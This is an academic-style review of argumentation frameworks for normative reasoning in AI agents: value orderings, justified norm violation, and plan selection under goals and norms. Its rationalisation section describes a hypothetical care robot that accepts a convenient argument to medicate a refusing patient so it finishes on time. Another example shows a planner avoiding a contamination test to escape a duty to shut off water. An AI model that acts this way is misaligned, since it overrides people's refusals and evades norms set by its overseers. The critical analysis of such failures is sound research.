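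Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, use the ant and the grasshopper as an example. In summer, one argument favors working, which protects life, and another favors playing, which promotes pleasure. An individual may reasonably prefer a short and merry life to a long and dull one, so these arguments alone do not produce a norm for everyone. To find one, Bench-Capon and Modgil borrow John Rawls's device of choosing rules without knowing one's own position in society. Rawls held that people in this situation would choose the option best for whoever ends up worst off.

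If both agents play, or if one works and refuses to share, the worst-off agent dies. If one works and shares, the worst-off agent has worked all summer and given away part of the harvest. If both work, the worst-off agent has worked but keeps the surplus. This last outcome is the best of the four for the worst-off agent, which supports a norm that everyone must work in summer.

Any single agent could still gain by playing and begging for food in winter. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore add a second norm requiring workers to refuse food to anyone who chose not to work. They cite simulations in which norms collapsed when violators went unpunished.

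The second norm is harder to justify, and any justification depends on how the designer labels the actions. If refusing food promotes the ant's pleasure but sacrifices the grasshopper's life, the refusal looks heartless. If refusing food promotes justice and giving it promotes mercy, a society could defend the refusal as necessary to keep everyone working. The grasshopper dies under either description, so the designer has settled much of the moral question by choosing the labels, before anyone ranks the values.

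### When to break a norm

Because a norm is a stored conclusion, it can be wrong in circumstances its makers did not consider. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of a park with bollards that keep vehicles out to protect visitors. When a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance.

A written rule backed by a penalty at least lets the ambulance driver choose, but the penalty still discourages her from entering when she should, unless she trusts the authorities to excuse her. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that an agent working in an unpredictable environment must be able to set its norms aside and reason directly about the values they serve. It has a case for breaking a norm when complying would damage those values or others it ranks higher. It can use the same reasoning to work out which way of breaking the norm does the least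 damage.

Bench-Capon and Modgil's main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left. The rule serves progress and safety, but a driver who never crossed to the right could not pass a parked van. They describe each situation with four facts: whether something blocks the lane, whether a vehicle is approaching and can stop, whether the driver's own vehicle can stop, and whether there has been a collision. They start with a stationary obstruction, an oncoming vehicle that can stop, a driver who can also stop, and no collision.

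Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. Five values are at stake: each driver's progress, each driver's safety, and the safety of pedestrians. The table groups the actions by how they affect these values.

| Driver's action | Oncoming driver's action | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Any | Driver's progress and safety, because the driver hits the obstruction |
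| Stop | Any | Driver's progress |
| Change lane | Continue or slow down | Both drivers' progress and safety, in a head-on collision |
| Change lane | Stop | Oncoming driver's progress |
| Change lane | Change lane | Oncoming driver's progress and safety |
| Change lane | Mount the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mount the pavement | Any | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

In the first two rows the driver obeys the rule, but both options demote a value that the rule exists to protect, which gives the driver a reason to consider breaking it. Changing lane works well only if the oncoming driver stops. A driver who ranks safety above progress will therefore stop and wait, while a reckless one will pull out and rely on the other driver to be more careful. Mounting the pavement doesn't depend on the other driver but puts pedestrians at risk. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the agent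 could build arguments about what the other driver is likely to do, or calculate the expected value of each action. They think most people would obey the rule here.

Now suppose the other lane is empty. Changing lane demotes none of the five values, while stopping still prevents the driver from making progress and mounting the pavement still endangers anyone walking there. The driver should therefore break the rule by changing lane. This holds whatever the driver's priorities, because waiting behind the van is not the best option under any ranking of the values.

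This argument depends on the lane being empty. A driver who has missed a motorcycle will construct the same argument and cause a crash. Keeping left protects people from such errors, but the model does not count this benefit, because the rule has no weight beyond its effect on the five values in the state the driver believes they are in. A designer could add a value for being predictable to other drivers, or require stronger evidence for violating the rule than for complying with it. Bench-Capon and Modgil worked the example by hand, so it shows how such reasoning could go but is not evidence of how a vehicle using it would perform.

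Some cases have no uniquely correct answer. Suppose the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for singing all summer, and then the harvest fails. The ant will starve if it pays, and the grasshopper will starve if it doesn't. In support of breaking the promise, Bench-Capon and Modgil cite Thomas Aquinas, who held that taking another's property in urgent need is not properly theft. They also accept that an ant could choose to die rather than act dishonourably. On their view, morality may fix only part of the value order and leave the rest to the agent.

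### Arguments that attack attacks

In a value-based framework the ranking comes from outside, and no argument can challenge it. Modgil's extended argumentation framework brings preferences into the debate by allowing an argument to attack an attack. It has three parts:

⟨Args, Att, AttAtt⟩,

where Att ⊆ Args × Args contains the ordinary attacks and AttAtt ⊆ Args × Att contains the attacks on those attacks. If X attacks Y's attack on Z, and X′ attacks Z's attack on Y, then X and X′ express opposite preferences and must attack each other.

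Whether an attack succeeds now depends on which other arguments the agent has accepted. Relative to a set S, Y defeats Z if Y attacks Z and no argument in S attacks that attack. S can contain both Y and Z if Z does not attack Y back and S also contains an argument that cancels Y's attack. When S defends a member by defeating its attacker, S must also protect that defeat from arguments that would cancel it. With these changes, Dung's definitions of admissible sets and preferred extensions still apply.

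Modgil and Luck's *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals* gives a small example in which two agents discuss the weather in Hawaii.

- A: it will be cool, according to the BBC.
- B: it will be hot, according to CNN.
- C: the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN.

Argument A, based on the BBC's forecast, and argument B, based on CNN's, attack each other. C attacks B's attack on A, so A defeats B and B does not defeat A. The only preferred extension is {A, C}. C stops CNN's forecast from overturning the BBC's, but it isn't evidence that CNN's forecast is wrong.

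The other agent can dispute the preference by replying that CNN's forecasts have been statistically more accurate (D), which cancels A's attack on B. C and D express opposite preferences, so they attack each other and the forecasts are deadlocked again. She then argues that statistics are a more rational basis for comparison than an instinct about trustworthiness (E), which cancels C's attack on D. The preferred extension becomes {B, D, E}, so the agents should expect hot weather.

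This also fixes the medication case. K can now attack M's attack on N instead of M itself, so M and K are both acceptable, meaning that the patient is mistaken but her refusal still counts. G and N return to deadlock, with preferred extensions {M, K, G} and {M, K, N}. If someone adds P, the argument that a competent adult's autonomy matters more than her health, P cancels G's attack on N. The only preferred extension is then {M, K, P, N}, so the robot should withhold the drug. If a nurse then points out that the patient is delirious, this defeats P and the deadlock returns.

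*Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) explains why P should attack G's attack on N rather than G itself. Suppose the patient withdraws her refusal, which defeats N. If P attacked G directly, giving the medication would still be unacceptable, even though nobody now objects to it. If P attacks only G's attack on N, G becomes acceptable once N is defeated. This is the right result because a preference for autonomy is a reason to favor N over G only when the two conflict.

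The same structure distinguishes an exception to a norm from a justified violation. The norm that everyone must work in summer attacks the argument for resting. If the grasshopper is too ill to work, her illness cancels that attack. The norm remains in force, but it does not apply to her, so she has not broken it. In a justified violation, an argument defeats the norm itself. A driver who mounts the pavement to avoid a collision has broken a traffic rule but has an argument that excuses it. If such cases become common, lawmakers may turn the excuse into an exception so that later drivers don't have to work it out again.

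Bench-Capon and Modgil apply this to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The amendment attacks the argument for searching a suspect's property, and a warrant cancels the attack. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed officers to search a car without a warrant because the car could have left the jurisdiction before they obtained one. This automobile exception also cancels the attack.

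Later cases added three more arguments. The first, that officers could have obtained a warrant, attacks the automobile exception. The second, that people expect less privacy in a car, which the police may stop and inspect under traffic law, cancels that attack. The third, that the car was on private land, defeats the second.

In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the car was in the suspect's driveway and the suspect was in custody. The private-land argument defeats the claim that people expect less privacy in cars, so the argument that police could have obtained a warrant defeats the automobile exception, and the amendment's attack on the search stands. In *Chambers v. Maroney* (1970), the car was at a police station, so the private-land argument does not apply and the exception survives. The officers may search, but whether they do depends on how they rank privacy and law enforcement. The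 analysis shows that the framework can represent layered exceptions, but it does not test whether the framework could predict a new ruling, because the outcomes of both cases were already known.

### Comparing whole cases

The AI researcher Bart Verheij takes a different approach to values in argument. Bench-Capon attaches one value to each argument and compares the values. Verheij compares complete descriptions of situations, which he calls cases, and derives the valid arguments from the comparison. A case model is a pair (C, ≥). C is a finite set of consistent, mutually exclusive descriptions, and ≥ ranks all of them, with ties allowed. An argument from premises φ to conclusion ψ is presumptively valid if there is a case ω in C such that:

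ω implies both φ and ψ, and
ω ≥ ω′ for every case ω′ in C that implies φ.

The agent finds the cases that fit what it knows, and any conclusion that holds in a top-ranked one of these is presumptively valid. The argument is conclusive if at least one case fits the premises and the conclusion holds in every case that does.

One of Verheij's examples has three cases, ranked from most to least preferred.

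1. The driver continues normally.
2. There is a risk of collision and the driver stops abruptly.
3. There is a risk of collision, someone is close behind, and the driver brakes carefully.

If the driver knows only that there is a risk of collision, cases 2 and 3 both fit, and case 2 ranks higher, so the driver should stop abruptly. If someone is also close behind, only case 3 fits, and the driver should brake carefully. The new information reverses the conclusion, although the model contains no explicit attack.

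This model treats values as ordinary parts of a case. One case might describe driving to maximise speed, and another driving to maximise safety. If the driver ranks the two equally, each is a presumptively valid conclusion but their conjunction is not, which corresponds to having two preferred extensions.

Ranking whole cases lets a designer put autonomy first when the patient risks a headache and beneficence first when she risks death, without choosing one order for every situation. It also suits Verheij's aim of connecting qualitative rankings with numerical measures such as probability and utility. However, someone has to supply and rank the cases. If the facts given to the robot include the patient's delirium and no case mentions delirium, no case fits and no conclusion is valid. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's procedure can still build arguments for combinations of circumstances that nobody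 listed, if its diagram covers the relevant actions and values.

### Deciding whether to comply

Much of the work on legal argument takes the position of a judge, who decides after the event whether someone broke the law. Ceci and Bianculli argue in *Beyond the Digital Judge* that an agent deciding beforehand whether to comply has a different problem, because it has to act on incomplete information about what will happen, while a judge works with established facts. The agent's decision also depends on its values and its attitude to risk.

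They illustrate the role of risk with a passenger who considers riding a bus without a ticket. If the fine is €10 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected cost is €1, so on that calculation alone it is rational to skip any ticket that costs more than €1. An agent that reasoned only in this way would break any law when the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. Ceci and Bianculli point out that people also break rules because two rules conflict, because breaking one would make work safer, or because they believe the rule is wrong.

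Their main example is a doctor who helped patients to die in a country that prohibited assisting suicide unless the act was intended to relieve pain. He maintained that he aimed to relieve suffering and that death was only a consequence, and juries acquitted him several times. He later gave a lethal injection himself and publicly admitted it, hoping a court would declare such acts lawful, but was convicted of second-degree murder. His decision to act and his reading of the word "pain" supported each other. If the exception covered his patients, he had not broken the law.

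Ceci and Bianculli conclude that an agent deciding whether to comply makes two connected choices, one between actions and one between interpretations of the law. They suggest that value-based argumentation, which researchers have used mainly to model judgments, could represent both. They support this with two anonymised real cases, the doctor's and that of a cryptocurrency firm that knowingly handled payments for sanctioned groups. The cases don't show how often people reason this way, but the doctor's case shows why it may be hard to tell an honest exception from a convenient one.

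### Where the value order comes from

A critic could object that the ethics lies entirely in how the values are ranked, and that the argumentation only works out the consequences of that ranking. In the medication case, reversing two values reverses the decision. A selfish agent and a saintly one can use the same framework, and each will find its preferred action acceptable. On this view, a designer who installs a value-based framework still has the whole moral problem to solve.

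The framework does not supply an order of values, as the objection points out, but less depends on that order than the objection implies. With M present and K absent, giving the medication is acceptable to every audience. The driver facing an empty lane should also pass the van under any ranking. In such cases the facts and the attacks determine the decision, and a designer can use the framework to identify which decisions depend on the order. The moral ranking that Atkinson and Bench-Capon applied to Hal and Carla also excludes the selfish agent, without requiring a choice between autonomy and beneficence.

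Extended frameworks also let an agent argue for its ranking of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil try this with Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a psychological theory that puts food and shelter first, then safety and order, then belonging, esteem and finally self-fulfilment. They treat the hierarchy as an argument that more basic needs come first. This argument attacks the preference for pleasure over life, which leaves the argument for working in summer as the only one undefeated.

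The hierarchy is less helpful in winter. The ant wants its surplus for a feast, which serves belonging, but the grasshopper needs food to live, so putting basic needs first would seem to require the ant to share. To justify refusal, Bench-Capon and Modgil consider only the ant's needs and leave out the grasshopper's first-level need for food. They describe punishment as serving order, a second-level need, and compassion as serving belonging, a third-level one. Another problem is that Maslow's theory describes what motivates people, and it would take a further argument to show that what motivates them first should also come first morally.

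Any argument for a ranking of values can face this kind of challenge, and the chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. Designers can look for a stopping point in court decisions or a society's moral stories, and several methods infer a ranking from these sources. The framework helps by showing where the reasons stop, so that someone who rejects the decision can identify the preference that produced it.

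### Rationalisation

A more troubling objection is that an agent able to justify breaking norms may find justifications that suit its goals. Suppose the care robot's goal is to finish its round by noon, and a patient delays it by refusing her medication. M would end the delay by showing that her refusal rests on a mistake. The robot may accept M because it serves this goal, and would then have an argument for medicating her that is acceptable to every audience. An agent that could not break the norm against medicating people who refuse would have no use for such an argument.

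In the main example of Modgil and Luck's framework, an agent attending a conference in Hawaii wants to stay on Waikiki beach, but a norm requires a cheap hotel. A second agent argues that norms take priority over desires. The traveller replies with what Modgil and Luck call a "selfish" ordering, which puts its desire first, and argues that this ordering should prevail because the project has plenty of money left. No one counters this argument, so the traveller's desire overrides the norm.

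An enforcement agent then threatens to withhold funding for a meeting in Leipzig. The traveller decides the beach is worth the penalty. It finally agrees to the cheap hotel when another agent offers it a laptop. Every step follows the framework's rules, and the traveller never has to show that its ordering is fair to anyone else.

The framework does limit one kind of rationalisation. Modgil and Luck require agents to settle the facts behind a goal before arguing about whether to pursue it, so that an agent's desires cannot influence its beliefs. If the care robot had to establish M in a separate debate, where a nurse could question the evidence, its desire to finish by noon could not count in M's favour. This protection matters especially in value-based frameworks, because truth outranks every other value there and a false factual claim can therefore defeat any norm, however important the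 value behind it.

Once the arguments, attacks and value order are fixed, the acceptable arguments follow by calculation, so the agent's goal can influence the result only through these inputs. Besides misjudging the facts, an agent could stop looking for objections once its preferred action survives, label an action with a flattering value, or choose a value order to suit the occasion. Settling the facts first does not prevent the last three. For example, the robot might check every refusal for mistakes but never check a consent. Even if each finding were accurate, the overall pattern would favour giving the drug.

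Some safeguards follow from how the methods work. A designer can fix the value order before the agent knows which decision it will face, and can require the agent to apply the same order when the parties change places. The traveller would then have to let other agents put their desires above norms whenever the budget was high. Someone with a different goal can supply the missing objections, as the nurse does when she says that the patient is delirious. Once an agent has used an exception, that exception can be recorded and applied to later cases where it is inconvenient.

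These safeguards need time and other participants, and an agent making an urgent decision alone may have neither. A fixed norm is more reliable in such cases if the designer foresaw the situation. It is not more reliable for the ambulance at the bollards, where the driver needs some authority to decide that the norm has failed. Bench-Capon and Modgil make a good case for giving agents that authority in principle, but their examples do not measure how often an agent would use it wrongly. A designer could reasonably allow violations only where the argument for breaking the norm holds under every acceptable value order and someone else can check the facts. That rule would let the driver pass the parked van, and would stop the robot from medicating a patient when its reason is a mistake that only the robot has noticed.

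## Choosing a whole plan under goals and norms

The driver behind the parked van makes one decision, and its effects are over within seconds. An agent with a longer task has to choose a sequence of actions, and whether a step is acceptable can depend on what comes before and after it. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, give the example of a software agent that plans for a team responding to an earthquake. The team wants to run a hospital, which needs medics, water and medicine from time 5 to time 8. It also wants a secure camp with a shelter at time 15. Three norms apply:

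- Tremor rule: do not start building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a tremor.
- Contamination rule: start shutting off the water within 2 time units of detecting contamination.
- Shelter rule: do not start shutting off the water within 3 time units of finishing a shelter.

Shutting off the water at time 6 would close the hospital, but at time 15 it would not affect the hospital. The same action is obligatory just after the team detects contamination and forbidden just after the team finishes a shelter. An agent that considered only the current step could not distinguish these situations or foresee that testing the water now may later force it to choose between a norm and a goal.

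Some planners avoid such conflicts by deleting any action that would cause one. Shams and colleagues point out that such a planner returns no plan if every available action causes a conflict. Their agent also considers plans that break norms and then uses arguments to work out which violations it can justify.

### The planning model

Shams, De Vos and colleagues, in *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, set out the basic model in 2016. It extends STRIPS, a standard language for planning problems, and describes a problem as

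P = (FL, Δ, A, G, N).

- FL is the set of basic facts that can be true or false, and Δ contains the ones that are true at the start.
- A is the set of actions. Each has preconditions, which must hold for as long as the action lasts, effects, which occur when it ends, and a duration d.
- G is the set of goals. Each goal is a set of facts that must all hold at once.
- N is the set of norms. Each norm is an obligation or a prohibition with a triggering action a, a target action b and a deadline dl.

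If the agent starts the triggering action at time t, the norm covers the period

t + d(a) ≤ time < t + d(a) + dl.

The agent complies with an obligation by starting the action b in this period, and with a prohibition by not starting b in it. A plan is a list of actions with their starting times. It must respect the preconditions, avoid overlaps between incompatible actions and achieve at least one goal.

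### Arguments about a plan

The agent builds a separate argumentation framework for each plan. One argument says that the agent should carry out the plan. There is also an argument for each goal that at least one plan can achieve, and an argument for each norm that this plan triggers. Five critical questions produce the attacks:

1. Does the plan miss a goal? If so, the argument for that goal attacks the plan.
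2. Does the plan violate a norm? If so, the argument for that norm attacks the plan.
3. Do two goals conflict? If so, their arguments attack each other.
4. Do a goal and a norm conflict? If so, their arguments attack each other.
5. Do two norms conflict? If so, their arguments attack each other.

Two goals conflict if they require opposite facts. An obligation conflicts with a goal if the obligatory action would undo part of the goal. A prohibition conflicts with a goal if only the forbidden action can produce something the goal requires. Two norms conflict if the plan's timing makes it impossible to comply with both.

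Attacks on the plan always succeed, whatever the agent's preferences. An attack between goals and norms fails if the agent strictly prefers the target to the attacker. A plan is justified if its argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. Shams and colleagues use preferred extensions because an agent facing an unresolved conflict should be free to choose either side, whereas the grounded extension would include neither.

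A plan is justified exactly when each goal it misses and each norm it violates is defeated by a goal it achieves or a norm it complies with. Each failure must therefore result from a conflict with a goal or norm that the plan satisfies.

### Choosing the best plan

Several plans may pass this test, so the agent compares them in order:

1. A justified plan is better than an unjustified one.
2. Between justified plans, the one with the better set of achieved goals wins.
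3. If their goals are equally good, the one with the less serious set of violations wins.

The agent compares sets of goals using the democratic ordering, in which a set S is at least as good as a set T if, for every goal only in T, some goal only in S is strictly preferred to it. It compares violations in the same way, except that violating a stronger norm makes a plan worse. If its preferences are too incomplete to order the sets, it counts instead, choosing the plan that achieves more goals and then the one that violates fewer norms.

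Suppose a care robot's goals are for a patient to have eaten lunch (g1) and to have done her walking exercises (g2). Norm n1 forbids starting the exercises within four hours of giving her a painkiller that makes her unsteady. All three of the robot's plans include the painkiller, so they all trigger n1. The norm conflicts with g2, because only the exercises can achieve that goal, and nothing conflicts with g1.

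| Plan | Goals achieved | Norm n1 | Attacks on the plan | Justified without preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1 and g2 | Violated | From n1 | Yes, because g2 defeats n1 |
| 2 | g1 | Complied with | From g2 | Yes, because n1 defeats g2 |
| 3 | g2 | Violated | From g1 and n1 | No, because nothing defeats g1 |

The preferred extensions for plan 1 are {plan 1, g1, g2} and {g1, n1}. For plan 2 they are {plan 2, g1, n1} and {g1, g2}. Plan 3 fails because the robot has no excuse for forgetting lunch. Plan 1 beats plan 2 because it achieves two goals and plan 2 achieves one, so the robot does not go on to compare violations.

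Ranking g2 against n1 removes one side of their mutual attack:

| Preference | Justified plans | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| g2 over n1 | 1 | 1 |
| n1 over g2 | 2 | 2 |

If the robot prefers n1, g2 no longer defeats that norm, so plan 1 is no longer excused for violating it. If the robot prefers g2, n1 no longer excuses plan 2 for missing the exercises. The second preference doesn't change which plan is chosen, but the robot now rejects plan 2 because it is unjustified, rather than because it loses on a count.

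With no preferences, the robot makes an unsteady patient walk because it compares goals before norms. Shams and colleagues note that a designer can swap the two steps. Putting norms first would make plan 2 win, and it seems the safer default for an agent whose norms protect people. Counting also depends on how the designer divides up the goals, since splitting one goal into two makes it count twice.

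The switch from preferences to counting can have odd effects, because the agent makes it for all plans at once. Suppose two plans are justified, one achieving goal a and the other achieving goals b and c. The agent prefers a to b and a to c, but has no preference between b and c. If these are its only plans, it chooses the plan that achieves a. Suppose the agent then gains two poor plans, one that achieves only b and one that achieves only c. It can't order these two, so it abandons the democratic ordering for all its plans and counts goals instead. It now chooses the plan that achieves b and c, although neither new plan was a serious option. Switching separately for each pair of plans would avoid this problem but could make the ranking circular.

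The criterion can also produce a tie. In the 2016 paper's example, an employee wants to go on strike, submit a report and obtain a certificate. The two best plans both obtain the certificate and violate a duty to attend a meeting, but one includes the strike and the other the report. The 2019 paper allows an agent to choose between tied plans at random. That is reasonable for two equally good routes, but few people would decide whether to strike that way.

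### What Shams and colleagues proved

The conclusions in any extension are consistent. If a preferred extension contains a plan's argument, it also contains the arguments for every goal the plan achieves and every norm the plan complies with, and it defeats the arguments for the goals the plan misses and the norms it violates. Only one preferred extension can contain the plan's argument, and that extension is also stable, so no argument is left undecided. The 2016 paper uses these results to build a dialogue in which the agent explains its plan.

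Another result applies when the agent can rank all its goals and norms, with ties allowed, and the top-ranked ones do not conflict with each other. Every justified plan then achieves all the top-ranked goals and complies with all the top-ranked norms that it triggers. A designer who puts n1 alone at the top can therefore be sure that the robot will not choose a plan that violates n1.

The guarantee is weaker lower in the ranking. The 2019 paper considers two justified plans whose extensions differ in only one goal or norm, apart from the plans themselves. The plan with the preferred item is better unless that item is a norm and the other is a goal. In that case, the plan that achieves the goal is better, because the agent compares goals first. An agent can therefore violate a norm to achieve a goal it ranks below that norm, provided something else in the plan excuses the violation.

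### Maintenance goals and deadlines

In the 2016 model, a goal only has to hold at one moment, and a conflict between a goal and a norm applies regardless of timing. This rules out some sensible plans. The care robot could achieve both goals and comply with n1 by supervising the exercises in the morning and giving the painkiller afterwards. The model excludes this plan because it lists g2 and n1 as conflicting, and no plan may satisfy both.

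The 2019 model adds maintenance goals, which must hold throughout a period. Each goal now has a start time and an end time, and conflicts depend on when things happen:

- Two goals conflict only if they require opposite facts and their periods overlap.
- An obligation conflicts with a goal if the obligatory action would undo part of the goal, and every permitted time for finishing it falls within the goal's period.
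- A prohibition conflicts with a goal if the forbidden action would contribute to the goal, and some of the times at which it would have finished fall within the goal's period.

Suppose the exercises take an hour and g2 has to hold from 5 to 6 p.m. The robot finishes giving the painkiller at noon, so n1 forbids it to start the exercises between then and 4 p.m. Any forbidden session would end before 5 p.m., so n1 and g2 no longer conflict. Plan 1's violation of n1 and plan 2's failure to include the exercises are therefore both unjustified. The robot should do the exercises in the morning or start them at exactly 4 p.m., so that they finish by 5 p.m. Because the model represents time, it can distinguish a real dilemma from poor scheduling.

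Shams and colleagues apply the model to four plans for the earthquake team.

| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital and camp | Shelter rule |
| 2 | Hospital and camp | Contamination rule and shelter rule |
| 3 | Camp | None |
| 4 | Camp | Contamination rule and shelter rule |

They find the first three justified and choose plan 1. If the agent prefers the shelter rule to the hospital, only plan 3 remains.

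Some of these verdicts do not follow from the paper's definitions. Shams and colleagues treat the shelter rule as conflicting with the hospital, but the rule forbids shutting off the water, and the hospital needs that water. Plan 1 is justified for a different reason. The team detects contamination at time 15, so the contamination rule requires it to start shutting off the water before time 17, but the shelter rule forbids this from time 14 until time 17. Plan 2 violates the shelter rule by shutting off the water at time 15, long after the contamination deadline, so nothing excuses the violation. Plan 3 misses the hospital goal because the team fetches medicine too late, and no norm required the delay. Under the definitions as written, plan 1 is the only justified plan, and preferring the shelter rule to the hospital makes no difference.

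According to the model, the team has an even better plan, which is to follow plan 1 but never test the water. This is disturbing because people may still drink contaminated water. The contamination rule applies only after the agent detects contamination, and detecting it is one of the agent's own actions. If the team skips the test and the shutdown, and fetches more medicine until the shelter rule expires, it achieves both goals and violates no norms. An agent that searches through all possible plans will find such gaps, so when a norm depends on a discovery, the designer also needs a norm that requires the agent to look. Here it could be an obligation to test the water soon after detecting a tremor.

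The 2019 model has other acknowledged limits. It assumes that actions always have their expected effects and are never interrupted. Only actions can trigger norms, so a rising river could not trigger an obligation to open a dam. The model also can't handle a goal that the agent may achieve at any time before a deadline. The agent might miss such a goal for a different reason at each moment, which makes it hard to identify a single conflict as the excuse for missing it.

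### Comparing paths directly

Oren, in *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, had already applied argumentation to whole sequences of actions. He uses the same kind of transition system as Atkinson and Bench-Capon, and puts all possible paths through it into a single framework. Each path has an argument for it, and these arguments all attack each other because only one path can happen. There are also arguments for preferring one path to another because it achieves a goal that the other misses, or because it avoids a violation. These preference arguments cancel attacks, as in Modgil's extended frameworks. An argument that the agent had permission can defeat the claim that a violation occurred.

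In Oren's example, an employee can go to work or visit her sick mother in hospital, and her boss can fire her or keep her on. She wants to see her mother and keep her job, while he wants the work done. He is obliged not to fire her, but is permitted to if she stays away from work. Several paths are acceptable under these goals and norms. If she ranks the visit above her job, only the path where she visits her mother and keeps her job remains.

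Oren calls this result odd. It arises because the boss is permitted to fire the employee but, in the model, has no reason to do so. He then gives the boss a further goal, that the employee keeps her job if the work is done and loses it if not. The only remaining path is now the one in which she visits her mother and loses her job. As with the missing label in the insulin case, the calculation was correct but the description of the problem was incomplete.

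Shams and colleagues argue that their model explains failures better than Oren's. Oren's framework can show why one path is preferable to another, but it does not represent conflicts between goals and norms. To learn why a path misses a goal, one has to examine every path that achieves that goal. In the care robot's framework, the attack between g2 and n1 shows the reason directly.

Oren's account has strengths that theirs lacks, including permissions, several agents, and preferences that other arguments can challenge. It also records to whom each obligation is owed. The person owed the obligation prefers compliance, and the person who has it may comply out of concern for them or to avoid a penalty. But the framework merges everyone's preferences into one and looks for a path that all the agents can agree on, so it can't represent an agent responding as well as it can to other people's choices.

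### Verifying a plan before arguing about it

Both accounts judge plans by goals and norms. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* judges them by their effects on values, and it uses modal logic to establish those effects before any argument begins. In this logic, □α p means that p is true after action α. The formula

+v □α₁ … □αₙ p

means that the actions α₁ to αₙ bring about p and that at least one of them promotes value v. Replacing + with − gives the formula for demotion. A program can check each formula against the transition system, so the agent argues only from verified claims about what the plan does.

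In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy. It values safety most, then its own good condition, then privacy.

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Through a neighbour's garden | Nothing | Privacy |
| By the road, without using the crosswalk | Privacy | Safety |
| By the road and the crosswalk, then through water | Privacy and safety | Good condition |

Each value that a route promotes gives an argument for the route, and each value it demotes gives an argument that blocks it. Arguments for different routes attack each other, as do an argument for a route and one that blocks it. An attack fails if its target is based on a more important value. The robot takes the third route because safety is more important than avoiding water damage to itself.

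The paper proves that no extension recommends more than one plan and that every preferred extension is stable. The method can select a plan that demotes the most important value, although the paper says it does not. For example, suppose safety is the most important value and a route uses one crosswalk but ignores another, so it both promotes and demotes safety. The arguments for and against the route defeat each other, and one preferred extension still recommends the route.

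The method has the opposite problem with harmless plans. Suppose the robot can take either the road without the crosswalk or a footpath that affects none of its values. The risk to safety rules out the road, but the footpath promotes nothing and so has no argument in its favour. The robot therefore finds no acceptable plan, even though the footpath is harmless. A designer could fix this by giving every plan that achieves the goal a basic argument, as Oren does. The method also handles only one goal and no norms, so it cannot replace the model of Shams and colleagues.

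### The cost of listing plans

All these methods compare plans that the agent has already found, and finding them can take far more work than arguing about them. If an agent can start one of m actions or none at each of T time steps, there are (m + 1)ᵀ possible schedules. With 7 actions and 13 steps, that is 8¹³, or about 550 billion. Preconditions rule out most of them, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

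Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, built a planner for a problem of this size, a simpler version of the earthquake scenario. They used Answer Set Programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. They proved that every solution the program returns corresponds to a plan, and that every plan within the chosen time limit corresponds to a solution. They describe the program as a proof of concept, and this small scenario does not show how it would perform on a larger one.

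The 2017 program chooses between plans by adding the values of the achieved goals and subtracting a penalty for each norm violation. The hospital is worth 25 and the camp 18, and building a shelter too soon after a tremor carries a penalty of 5. Of the three solutions shown in the paper, one achieves only the hospital goal and scores 25. Another achieves both goals but builds too soon after two detected tremors, so it scores 33. The best achieves both goals without a violation and scores 43.

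Once the agent has a list of plans, the 2019 model needs only a small framework for each. In the earthquake example, each framework has six arguments: one for the plan, two for the goals and three for the norms. Oren puts all the paths in one framework, and his example already has 21 arguments for four one-step paths. He warns that the number of arguments can grow exponentially with the size of the transition system, which makes the approach practical only for small systems.

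An agent can save time by choosing from a library of ready-made plans or by searching only for short ones, but either shortcut can change what it considers justified. Shams and colleagues had to find a suitable maximum plan length by experiment. If the limit is too low, the agent may miss the only plan that complies with every norm. It may also conclude that a goal is impossible when longer plans would achieve it. The agent then has no argument for pursuing that goal and does not have to justify missing it.

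Interruptions add computation because the agent has to search again from its new situation. The 2017 paper describes how replanning would work but does not implement it. A designer who adds it must carry over any pending obligations. Otherwise, a team that detected contamination before the interruption could begin its new plan with no duty to shut off the water, because in the formal model only an action in the current plan can trigger a norm.

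## Weighing reasons with numbers

The planner that Shams and colleagues built in 2017 takes the plan with the highest total score, so an agent like this has only one acceptable choice unless plans tie for the highest score. People usually allow themselves more freedom. For example, few would call it wrong to spend spare money on dinner out, although giving it to an effective charity would do more good.

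The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* explains why this freedom is hard to account for if each reason has a single weight. Suppose a passer-by could save a child from a burning building but would suffer severe burns. Most people think she may go in or stay outside. With single weights, both choices are permissible only if the reasons for them balance exactly. Now suppose the child is holding a small dog. The reasons for going in become slightly stronger and outweigh the reasons for staying outside, so she must go in. It seems absurd that the dog's presence could make a heroic act a duty.

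The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that some reasons are "on a par", an imprecise kind of equality that small improvements do not normally upset. This would explain why the dog makes no difference. But Chris Tucker (2022) points out that buying a car and giving the money to charity can both be permissible even when giving would be better. Since one choice is better than the other, they are neither equal nor on a par.

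### Two weights for each reason

Tucker explains this by giving each reason two weights, which may differ. A reason's justifying weight is how strongly it pushes an option towards being permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it pushes the alternatives towards being impermissible. The pleasure of a dinner has enough justifying weight to make going out permissible, but too little requiring weight to make it a duty. Josh Gert had defended a similar distinction in *Requiring and justifying* (2003), arguing that giving each reason a single strength leads to counterintuitive claims about which reasons are roughly equal.

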